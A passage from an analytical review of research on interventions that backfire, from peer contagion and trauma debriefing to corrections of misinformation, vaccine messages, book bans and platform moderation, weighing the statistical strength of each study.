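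Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harm seen in middle age had not persisted, but it would be more accurate to say that the evidence for it had always been thin. Later follow-ups still count early deaths, so an effect on them can't wear off. The finding disappeared because the age limit and the method of comparison changed. The follow-up did not cover crime in old age, which matters more than mortality for deciding whether the programme backfired.

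### The dispute over peer contagion

McCord first suspected that the counsellors had raised the boys' hopes and that adult life had then disappointed them. Later she looked to the summer camps for an explanation. In *When interventions harm* (1999), she, Thomas Dishion and François Poulin argued that programmes can make troubled adolescents worse by bringing them together, which is the peer contagion hypothesis from the previous section. Boys who had been to camp once did no worse than their matched controls, but among boys who had been more than once, bad outcomes were about ten times as likely as among their controls.

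The ratio is striking, but counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may have chosen boys who were already in difficulty. If so, the matched controls are a poor comparison, because they weren't chosen for being in difficulty. The number of campers is also uncertain. McCord's 1978 paper, as quoted in the blog post *Although the participants liked the program, its measured outcomes were negative* (2022), gives it as a quarter of the treated boys, while her 1981 paper gives it as almost half.

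Weiss, Caron and colleagues raised further objections in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005). Most of the campers were not high-risk boys, so there were few delinquents to learn from. The harm also appeared only after about 30 years, although bad company should have had an effect by 1948 or 1956.

The other main evidence came from the Adolescent Transitions Program, which taught skills to high-risk adolescents in groups. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston (2001) found that over three years the groups increased self-reported smoking and teacher-reported delinquency. The effect was strongest in those who started with little delinquency, as the contagion hypothesis predicts. But Weiss and colleagues point out that one of the two control groups had not been randomly assigned, that several of the results were only marginally significant, and that parents' reports showed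 no harm after a year. Breath tests for carbon monoxide, which are more reliable than self-reports, also showed more smoking, but the difference was not significant.

Weiss and colleagues pooled 66 studies of treatment for conduct problems, with 115 treated groups. Treatments that brought young people together improved behavior by 0.79 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.68 for those that didn't. The group treatments were also less likely to produce a negative result. The researchers ran 18 tests for signs of contagion, such as worse results in longer programmes or in groups made up entirely of antisocial youth. Only one gave even marginal support, and it suggested that group treatments were most likely to do harm at around age 11.

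This is good evidence that ordinary group therapy does not usually backfire. It is weaker evidence about summer camps, because 87% of the group treatments used structured behavioral methods, with a therapist in the room, and contagion should be worst when nobody is directing the conversation. The comparison is also between studies rather than between randomly assigned groups. Weiss and colleagues found signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished, which inflates all the averages. The missing studies would bias the comparison only if failures of group treatment were more likely to go unpublished than failures of individual treatment.

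Programmes without peer groups have produced similar results, which is a further difficulty for the contagion hypothesis. In a 1970s experiment at a juvenile court, researchers assigned young offenders to a volunteer mentor, a tutor, group counselling or ordinary probation. Compared with those on ordinary probation, the mentored and counselled groups had more contact with the police, and the tutored group reported more offences. The volunteers had very little training, which could explain all three results.

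Gottfredson had a similar result in her own work. In the early 1980s, she randomly chose pupils from a pool of 1,161 who were at risk of failing or misbehaving, and schools in Charleston, South Carolina, gave them individual plans of counselling and tutoring. The help improved school performance, and 76% of the targeted pupils in the final year graduated, compared with 42% of the controls. But the targeted pupils also reported more involvement with drugs, the only significant difference among seven measures of problem behavior. The increase was large in only one school, where the staff could not explain the principles they were supposed to be following. It may be a chance finding, but if it is real, this kind of harm can occur without the influence of other troubled pupils.

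### Debriefing after trauma

In the 1980s and 1990s, people who had just been through an accident, an assault or a disaster were often offered psychological debriefing. In a single session, usually within days, they described what had happened and how they felt, and learned what reactions to expect. The aim was to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which the memory of the event keeps causing symptoms such as flashbacks and fear.

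Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed the randomised trials of debriefing for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. On average, debriefed people had worse symptoms than the comparison groups by 0.11 standard deviations after one to four months, 0.26 after six to thirteen months and 0.17 after three years. Only the middle difference was statistically significant, and only just, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.50. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* reports that six of the review's eleven trials were neutral and two were negative, and that those with the longest follow-up were more likely to be negative.

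The review firmly supports the conclusion that debriefing doesn't prevent PTSD. It is much less certain that debriefing causes PTSD, since the only evidence of harm is a borderline average at one of three time points. Rose and colleagues' recommendation to end compulsory debriefing was sensible either way, because nobody should have to sit through a distressing session that doesn't help them.

Debriefing looked effective because most debriefed people get better, but most people recover from a trauma without treatment. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a later meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, excluded studies without a control group because their apparent benefits were implausibly large. The controlled studies showed no consistent benefit, with four significantly positive results and one significantly negative.

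*Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that debriefing could do harm by making people go over the event again, which may interfere with a natural recovery already under way. If so, the problem is treating everyone, because most of those treated are already recovering and have little to gain from a treatment that could set them back.

### Mental health lessons for whole schools

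Lessons that teach emotional skills to every pupil raise the same worry. The largest test is the British MYRIAD trial, which Willem Kuyken and colleagues published in 2022. They randomly assigned more than 80 schools, with over 8,000 pupils in their early teens, either to teach mindfulness, the practice of paying calm attention to one's thoughts and feelings, or to continue their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. A year later there was practically no difference in behavior, well-being or risk of depression. A few secondary measures, including hyperactivity, were slightly worse in the mindfulness schools, but with so many measures this could easily be chance, so the result counts as a failure rather than a backfire.

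The WISE Teens trial in Sydney found that its course harmed the pupils who took it. The course taught ordinary pupils of about 13 an adapted form of dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who have severe difficulty controlling their emotions. According to the medical news site MDedge, 598 pupils took eight weekly sessions of about 50 minutes and 566 formed the control group. Those who took the course reported more depression, anxiety and overall difficulties than the control group. The effects were worse in boys but significant in both sexes. Most of the effects faded within months, but the pupils who took the course still reported poorer relationships with their parents half a year later.

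The pupils reported all of these outcomes themselves. An eight-week course that teaches teenagers to notice distress could make them more distressed, or better at recognizing distress that was already there. Ratings from parents or teachers would help to separate the two explanations. A count of pupils who later sought treatment would also help, though the course might change how readily pupils seek it.

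In their commentary *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*, Sandra and Inzlicht (2026) note that mental health problems among young people have grown along with efforts to raise awareness of them, and try to bring together explanations from several fields. The parallel growth is weak evidence of harm, since rising distress is also a good reason to hold more awareness campaigns. MYRIAD and WISE Teens tested different courses, so one null result and one harmful one do not contradict each other, but nobody yet knows which component explains the different results.

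### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centers in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, the number of late arrivals rose to about twice its earlier level in the centers with the fine and stayed roughly the same in the others. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and lateness did not fall.

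The fines did backfire, but the effective sample size is ten, because the researchers assigned centers rather than individual parents, and parents at one center can copy each other. There are 210 ways to pick six centers out of ten, so even if every fined center had more late parents than every unfined one, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 210. The result is strong enough to take seriously, but it doesn't establish how often fines backfire, especially since this fine was so small. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a parent who was late every working day for a month would have owed only about a seventh of that in fines.

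The household energy experiment by Schultz, Nolan and colleagues had many more participants but is weaker evidence of a backfire, because it had no untreated group.

### Death counts on Texas highways

From August 2012, electronic signs over Texas highways showed the number of people killed on the state's roads that year, usually only for one week a month, the week before a regular meeting of the state's transportation commission. Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen used this schedule as a natural experiment in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (2022). In a natural experiment, researchers study a treatment that circumstances assigned in a nearly arbitrary way.

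Hall and Madsen compared crashes on the road just past 880 highway signs in weeks when the signs displayed death counts and in the other weeks of the same months. Crashes were 4.5% more frequent over the 10 kilometers after a sign when the count was on display. The same weeks of the month had shown no such increase in the years before the campaign. By a rough calculation, displaying the counts caused about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas.

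The details fit the distraction hypothesis fairly well. The increase in crashes was larger when the displayed number was higher and on complicated stretches of road. It came from crashes between several vehicles, which small lapses of attention in traffic would tend to cause, and not from single cars leaving the road. If angry drivers had sped up in defiance, single-car crashes should have increased too.

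The study's main weakness is that the weeks with death counts always fell at the same time of the month, so the effect of anything else that began happening at that time after 2012 could be mistaken for an effect of the signs. The comparison with earlier years rules out a long-standing monthly pattern but not a new one. A new pattern is probably not the explanation, because it is hard to think of one that would grow with the death toll and be concentrated just past the signs.

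More importantly, the design can detect only short-lived effects. If the death counts made drivers more careful all month, drivers would also be more careful in the comparison weeks, and the comparison would miss the benefit. To measure it, Texas would have had to show the messages on only some highways for a year or more. The study is therefore good evidence that the messages caused crashes nearby while they were displayed, but weaker evidence that the campaign as a whole increased deaths.

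### Why the programmes did harm

The Texas study has some evidence on mechanism because its signs varied in content and location, but most of the trials have none. Random assignment can show that a prison visit increased offending, but every visit includes the tour, the shouting, the bus ride with other delinquents and the day off school, so comparison with a control group measures only their combined effect. Evaluators of a similar programme in Oklahoma remarked that it is odd to believe two hours in a prison can lead a teenager into crime if they are too short to deter one.

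One of the worst results came from the 1967 Michigan tour, which seems to have had no presentation at all. Petrosino and colleagues had at first suspected that the harshest presentations did the most damage, which would fit reactance, but the Michigan result doesn't fit that pattern. The boys went round in groups of 15, so contagion is possible, but nobody recorded what they said to each other.

Researchers can test which part of an intervention does harm by assigning the parts separately. In the Texas prison trial, 39% of the boys given a stay in prison followed by counselling reoffended, compared with 36% of those given the stay alone, 39% of those given counselling alone and 28% of those given neither. Each group had only about 40 boys, so the gap between 39% and 28% is only about one standard error. This is weak evidence for what the raw figures suggest, which is that counselling did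 as much harm as prison and that the two together did no more harm than either alone. A trial would need roughly 285 boys per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Researchers can also observe the suspected mechanism directly. Gottfredson and her colleagues observed after-school programmes and recorded how young people responded when someone talked approvingly about breaking rules. Encouragement from peers was more common in unstructured activities, and so was violence. More adult supervision did not counteract it. In some prevention lessons the adults also responded warmly to such talk, and pupils in those programmes came to see illegal and risky behavior as more common and acceptable than control pupils did. These group leaders were otherwise the most effective, so the harm may have come from the same friendliness that made them good at running a group.

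## Experiments on correcting false beliefs

Researchers have tried many times to reproduce the most famous backfire in this field, in which correcting a false belief strengthened it, and have mostly failed. These experiments are easy to repeat because they need only a survey and some volunteers, whereas few funders want to pay for another trial of prison visits.

### The Iraq weapons experiment

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested whether a fact-check in a news story changes the minds of people who would rather not believe it. In the autumn of 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press report of a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war and warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added that, according to the CIA, Iraq had neither stockpiles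 of weapons of mass destruction nor a programme to make them when the United States invaded in 2003. The students then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed both the stockpiles and the programme, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before American troops arrived.

Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22% agreed with the statement without the correction and 13% with it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect". They suggested that people silently argue against an unwelcome fact, and that these arguments leave them more convinced of their original belief.

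The gap between 32% and 64% amounts to only about four students and is roughly two standard errors, although an analysis of the full five-point ratings gave a clearer result. The wording is also a problem, because some conservatives may have taken the correction as partial support for the statement. The correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known chemical weapons, and the statement said that he had hidden or destroyed his weapons.

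In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test on 197 students, with a simpler statement and a correction that did not mention the destroyed weapons. The correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The researchers also looked separately at students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were conservatives. The estimated effect on those eight was towards stronger belief, but it was not significant even at the 10% level. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, describe this as another backfire, but eight students are too few to show one.

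The same students also read about tax cuts. Bush had said that his cuts helped to increase government revenue, and the correction pointed out that revenue fell from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003. Among the 60 conservatives, 67% of those who saw the correction agreed that the cuts had raised revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not see it. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, making this the stronger of the two backfires. Another correction addressed the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, a claim more likely to appeal to liberals. It worked on centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals. In a fifth experiment, correcting a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore had no significant effect.

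Two of the five corrections therefore backfired, both among conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler had named the subgroup in advance, but they predicted only that corrections would backfire "in some cases", so almost any mixture of results would have fitted their theory. Many readers nevertheless took the paper to show that all corrections are counterproductive, as Nyhan (2021) complained in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*.

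### Larger tests

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter applied the same design to 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They chose misleading statements by politicians of both parties on subjects where people seemed likely to resist correction. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections significantly improved the beliefs of liberals on 85% of the issues, of moderates on 96% and of conservatives on 83%. No correction backfired in any group.

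An earlier version of the research, reported by Poynter (2016), covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. Only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired, and simpler wording removed the effect. The original result may therefore have been more than chance, but if so, the complicated wording probably caused it, rather than a general tendency to resist facts.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, studied attitudes as well as beliefs, and gave people evidence or arguments about a disputed policy instead of correcting a false claim. The first of their three experiments took place about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. In it, 2,122 Americans saw either no information or graphs from an invented academic paper, which showed that gun control reduced deaths or that it failed to. In the second, 1,170 people watched videos about raising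 the minimum wage. In the third, 683 people with clear views on the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters crime.

When people changed their views, they mostly moved towards the evidence. Evidence against gun control reduced support by about 8 percentage points among those who had favored stricter gun laws. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it named a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video from each side. Reading two studies in favor of the death penalty, instead of two against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both opponents and supporters.

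Of the 24 effects that Guess and Coppock estimated, 23 were in the direction of the evidence and 11 were statistically significant. The 24 estimates are not independent, because each person answered more than one question, so the tally is weaker evidence than 24 separate results would be. Guess and Coppock point out that an average can't rule out backlash in individuals. If 80 people in 100 become less sure of a false claim and the other 20 become more sure by the same amount, average belief in the claim falls even though the correction backfired on those 20.

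### Unreliable survey questions

Counting the people who move the wrong way is unreliable, because answers to survey questions vary even when nobody's opinion has changed. Researchers measure a question's reliability by asking it twice and correlating the answers. Suppose someone's first answer is 3 points below the average on a scale from 0 to 10. By the formula for regression to the mean in the first section, the second answer will on average be about half a point higher if the reliability is 0.85, and 1.8 points higher if it is 0.40. A researcher who had corrected the belief in between, and had no control group, could mistake this increase for a backfire.

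Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed 72 measures from 31 studies. Researchers had reported a backfire on 37% of the measures that used a single question, but on only 8% of those that combined several questions, which are usually more reliable. A correction with no effect should look significantly harmful in only about 2.5% of randomised comparisons, so random error alone can't explain the 37%. For chance to produce that many backfires, researchers would also have had to search through subgroups or publish surprising results more readily than dull ones. Many did look at subgroups, and the review found that backfires attributed to people's politics or values came almost exclusively from subgroups, which differed from study to study.

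Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) then measured reliability directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and some saw a correction after each one. The claims covered topics from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. This delay matters because Wood and Porter had measured beliefs right after the correction, and some psychologists expected backfires to develop only as people forgot its details.

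In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of the people who saw a correction raised their belief in the claim by at least two points, compared with 24.0% of the control group, who saw no correction. Without the control group, the increases among people who saw corrections could be mistaken for a backfire effect. The first experiment did not assign people at random, but the second did, and it also found fewer increases among those who saw corrections. In both experiments, increases were not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims.

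Belief rose most often on the least reliable questions, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73. Part of this is due to the measure itself, since more people will move up by two points on any question where answers vary from one time to the next. So the correlation doesn't prove that unreliable questions caused the published backfires, most of which were differences between groups. The comparison with the control group is better evidence. Contrary to the original theory, the experiments also found that corrections were no more likely to backfire on claims that people considered important or had believed strongly.

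Nyhan now considers backfires "extremely rare in practice" and thinks false beliefs last for other reasons. One is that the effects of corrections fade. After President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had returned to its earlier level. Another reason is that corrections seldom reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A third is that politicians and partisan media keep repeating the false claims.

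### Vaccine messages

The case for a backfire is stronger for vaccines, though the backfire appeared in parents' intentions to vaccinate and not in the false belief. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) assigned 1,759 American parents to read one of four messages about the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), or a text about feeding birds. One message explained that there is no good evidence that the vaccine causes autism. It reduced the odds of stronger agreement that vaccines cause autism by 45% (95% interval 21% to 62%).

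However, the same message made some parents less willing to vaccinate. Among the third with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines, the estimated share who said they would be very likely to give MMR to a future child was 70% in the control group and 45% after the correction. These parents' attitudes averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, so as a group they were not committed opponents. Nyhan and colleagues suspected that the parents responded to the refutation of the autism claim by bringing other worries to mind. The message backfired in this group if its target was the intention to refuse the vaccine, although it succeeded in reducing belief in the myth.

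The researchers had predicted that both belief and intention would get worse among the parents least favorable to vaccines, so the intention result is better evidence than an effect found by searching through subgroups. But only the prediction about intention came true, and parents' intentions to vaccinate may not match what they do.

Two of the other messages also had unwelcome effects. Among the parents least favorable to vaccines, a mother's story of her baby's near-fatal measles raised the estimated share who thought serious side effects were very likely, from 7.7% to 13.8%. Pictures of sick children increased belief in a link between vaccines and autism, though the effect was barely statistically significant.

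Nyhan and Reifler found a similar pattern in 2015 with the flu vaccine. A correction reduced the belief that the vaccine can give people flu, but it also reduced the intention to get vaccinated among those most worried about side effects. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated that experiment with the same methods and questions and found no backfire. Haglin's finding is more direct evidence against the flu result than against the autism one.

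Clayton, Flynn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior*, used Vermont's vaccination records to test whether messages to parents changed vaccination as well as attitudes and intentions. In one trial they assigned parents to see no message, the health department's standard message, or the standard message with an added passage. One added passage corrected common myths, and another said that most Vermont parents vaccinate. The main analysis covered 678 parents and 1,070 children. A second trial tested messages on parents whose babies or toddlers were overdue for vaccines. Neither the myth correction nor the statement about other parents had a measurable effect on attitudes, intentions or vaccinations recorded several months later.

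The Vermont result makes a large, widespread harm unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a backfire among the most hesitant parents. The first trial excluded the least hesitant third of parents, yet fewer than a quarter of those who remained had ever delayed or refused a shot for their child. A loss of confidence in a small group could be hidden by the average. The correction also did no measurable good, which is discouraging for those who correct myths to raise vaccination rates.

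### Repeating the myth

Another theory holds that a correction spreads a myth by repeating it. Someone who reads that apricot seeds do not cure cancer may later remember only a connection between apricot seeds and cancer. Repetition does make uncorrected false claims more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Many guides therefore advised journalists and teachers to avoid repeating a myth while debunking it.

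Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, traced the only clear demonstration of such a backfire to an unpublished manuscript by Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz. People read a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had not seen the flyer.

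The memory errors alone would not show a backfire, because some readers would have believed the myths without the flyer. The difference in attitudes would, but other researchers have failed to reproduce it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer also cite a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections that repeated the myth worked about as well as those that did not. In some later experiments, repeating the myth just before the correction made the correction more effective, perhaps because readers could see exactly what was wrong.

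A correction should be most likely to backfire when people have never heard the myth, because the correction itself introduces it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues found a small backfire effect of this kind in their first experiment, but in general people who read the corrections believed the myths no more than people who had seen neither myth nor correction.

Ecker and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated a 2017 experiment in which a vaccine leaflet of myths and facts had seemed to backfire. They measured beliefs before the leaflet, straight after it and a week later, using several questions for each belief. They also added a leaflet that labelled the myths as myths but gave no facts, which should have made a backfire more likely. According to FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in a database of replications, none of the conditions increased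 vaccine misconceptions, either straight after the leaflet or a week later. The 2017 experiment had also used frightening messages, so the replication casts some doubt on whether fear did harm in the MMR trial too.

Distrust of the source may contribute more to backfire than repetition of the false claim. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment in which people read a correction without having seen the false claim first. Those with reason to be skeptical of the source relied on the false claim more in their written answers than people who saw no correction. One participant reasoned that if "they" denied that a sports arena had caused a government deficit, it probably had. That inference is reasonable if the source tends to deny true accusations. But the same participants' ratings on numerical scales showed no backfire, so the evidence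 is mixed.

Warning people in advance can also have mixed results. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports on short videos that taught viewers to recognize manipulative techniques. The videos sometimes made viewers worse at recognizing that harmless content was not manipulative (overshoot) and more willing to share certain manipulative posts (backfire). These effects were generally small and varied with context, and some could be due to chance because the study covered so many countries and outcomes.

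### Conversations with AI

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to the particular reasons a person gives for a belief. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The treated participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average and was still about as low two months later.

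This is a demanding test of the original backfire theory, because the participants chose the beliefs themselves and many held them strongly. A fall of that size makes it unlikely that backfire was common, although some individuals may still have become more convinced. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that such conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines. Participants in both experiments had agreed to take part in a study and read the replies, so the results can't show what would happen if a chatbot contradicted people who had not asked for its opinion.

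### Harm to attitudes and sharing

The remaining evidence of harm mostly comes from studies that measured something other than belief in a corrected claim. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account that retweeted politicians and commentators from the other side of politics for a month. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale on the most cautious estimate. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change was not significant. The study measured political attitudes, and the accounts posted partisan opinion, not corrections. The result may differ from Guess and Coppock's because a month of messages from political opponents irritates people more than a graph does.

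Mosleh and colleagues (2021) replied publicly to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, giving each a link to a fact-check. In the next 24 hours, the news sources these users retweeted were about 1% lower in quality, and their retweets were more partisan and contained more toxic language. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly. The experiment did not show whether the users still believed the original story. They could have accepted the correction and still been annoyed or embarrassed by it. If the aim was to reduce the sharing of unreliable news, the replies backfired, but only slightly and over a short period.

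Bélanger and colleagues (2020) tested counter-narratives, messages meant to make extremist groups less appealing. The messages reduced support for the terrorist organisation ISIS among people in general but tended to increase it among those most at risk of radicalisation. The study measured attitudes reported in a survey, and the harm was again in a subgroup, so the finding needs replication. It would matter a great deal if it held up, because the people at risk are the only ones who really need persuading.

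Correcting a false belief therefore does not usually strengthen it, and much larger experiments have failed to confirm even the weaker claim that it often does so among committed partisans. It is still plausible that people can accept a correction, or at least not believe the myth more, and yet become less willing to do what the correction was meant to encourage. The MMR trial is the best example because it measured both belief and intention. But related vaccine studies have not reproduced the harm, and the Twitter and ISIS results need replication.

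*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) advises people not to hold back from correcting misinformation for fear that the correction will backfire. That is good advice for someone who wants to correct a factual belief. A health department that wants more children vaccinated also needs to check vaccination records, because parents' beliefs could become more accurate while fewer parents bring their children in.

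## Studies of censorship and platform moderation

Governments, courts and social media companies can try to remove material or make it harder to find, rather than rebut it as fact-checkers do. The behavior they target is the reading or spreading of that material, and the best-known way such attempts can backfire is the Streisand effect.

### What famous cases leave out

Barbra Streisand sued over a photograph that had been downloaded six times, and the lawsuit brought more than 420,000 visitors in a month to the website hosting the picture. She lost and had to pay $177,000 in legal fees. She later wrote that she had objected only to the use of her name.

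Lists of similar cases can't show how often suppression fails, because nobody hears about the cases where it works. In 2009 the oil company Trafigura obtained a British court order that barred the *Guardian* from reporting on an internal investigation into toxic waste, and even from mentioning that the order existed. The order became famous because a member of parliament asked about it and Twitter users worked out the rest. Similar orders that worked would have stayed secret, so the list of famous failures could look the same whether British courts issued ten such orders that year or a thousand.

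### Banned books

Estimating how often censorship backfires requires a list of attempts that includes the unremarkable ones. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) came close to compiling such a list in *Book Bans in American Libraries*. They began with 468 books that American school districts or public libraries had banned, and obtained monthly loan data from libraries in 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022. They left out books published before 2010, many of which had long been known for being banned.

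Over the six months after the first ban, loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles rose about 12% relative to a comparison group of 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often. For the remaining 443 titles, the estimated rise was about 1%, which was not significantly different from zero. The headline figure of 12% therefore applies to about one banned book in twenty. Most of the others had been removed from shelves only in batches of eight or more, so they probably got little individual publicity.

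Even the 12% is less certain than it looks. The 25 titles are those with the most bans over the whole period, and a book gaining readers for some other reason may also attract more complaints. Loans of the banned books and the comparison books had moved together before the first ban, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The published margins of error also treat states as the independent units, but the bans applied to titles, and with only 25 of those the real uncertainty is probably larger. However, dropping any single title did not remove the effect, and the researchers found a similar rise in sales on Amazon.

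The loan data cover whole states, so they can't show what happened at the libraries that removed the books. A school board that only wanted a book off its own shelves may have succeeded. If the aim was to keep children in general from reading the books, the bans may well have backfired for the most prominent titles. In Seattle, where library records include the borrower's age group, children borrowed more of these books after bans began in other states.

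### Arrests in Saudi Arabia

Pan and Siegel (2019), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied 36 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned in connection with their online activity between 2010 and 2017. The 25 it later released tweeted less than before their arrest, and still did a year later. Arabic speakers rated their tweets about the regime from −1 for criticism to 1 for support. The average rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. It became negative again over the following year, but stayed less negative than before their arrest.

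The arrests did not have the same effect on other people. Twitter users kept mentioning and retweeting the prisoners about as often as before. Fourteen prominent critics whom the government had not imprisoned wrote as much as before and were no less critical. Google searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests, then soon returned to normal.

Pan and Siegel also conclude that the arrests produced a backlash, because the prisoners' followers became more critical of the regime. This is their weakest finding. The increases were not consistently significant, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar Saudis who followed nobody in prison, so criticism may have been growing anyway. The sample also included only followers who had interacted with a prisoner at least once before the arrest and once after it. It left out anyone too frightened to interact again, which makes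 deterrence harder to detect. The count of mentions and retweets doesn't have this problem, and it showed no decline. The arrests apparently silenced the prisoners but not their followers, which isn't enough to show that the arrests increased dissent overall.

### China's block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after mass protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts tracked the effects using posts that users had tagged with a mainland location. In their sample, the number of people posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400. The block therefore worked on Instagram itself, with no sign of a Streisand effect there.

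But the people who stayed on Instagram needed a virtual private network (VPN), which evades the block by routing traffic through another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. A VPN also opens sites that the government blocked years ago. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter from the mainland that day, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages jumped, including pages about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

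Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It doesn't require anger or curiosity about the censored material. Most of the accounts that the new Twitter users first followed belonged to entertainers and athletes.

The timing of the increase does not fit the obvious alternative explanation, the Hong Kong protests. Twitter use on the mainland barely changed during the first two days of protest, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong, where the block did not apply. The block backfired, at least for a while, if the government wanted to limit access to forbidden sites in general, but it may have succeeded if the main aim was to keep pictures of police using tear gas off mainland phones that week. Within months, the government also made VPNs harder to use.

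An experiment in Beijing suggests that most people with a way around censorship don't use it to read political news. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave randomly chosen university students 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the firewall. The experiment had 1,800 participants, including a control group without the tool. Nearly half of the students offered the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

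Comparing the numbers makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the firewall to stay on Instagram. By 1 November, the Chinese-language Twitter accounts they tracked had about 34,000 more followers than the previous month's trend predicted, which is less than 0.5% of even the lower estimate. A block that affects millions of people can therefore produce a noticeable number of new readers even if very few of those people are interested in politics.

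### Bans on Reddit

When a platform removes people or communities, they can go elsewhere, so a fall in bad behavior on that platform may mean the behavior has moved. Few studies report all three results needed for a full account: the change on the platform, the change off it, and the total change.

In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned several of its communities, known as subreddits, including r/FatPeopleHate and the racist r/CoonTown. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that many members of the banned subreddits left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The subreddits they moved into did not become noticeably more hateful. Later research found that some members moved to a rival site, Voat, and became more toxic there, but nobody has measured the combined effect across both sites.

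Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities to the websites that they set up after leaving Reddit. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which Reddit stopped most members from posting in during February 2020. The other was r/Incels, for men who blamed women and society for their lack of a partner, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers counted activity in the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it:

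| Community | People posting, before | People posting, after | Posts, before | Posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

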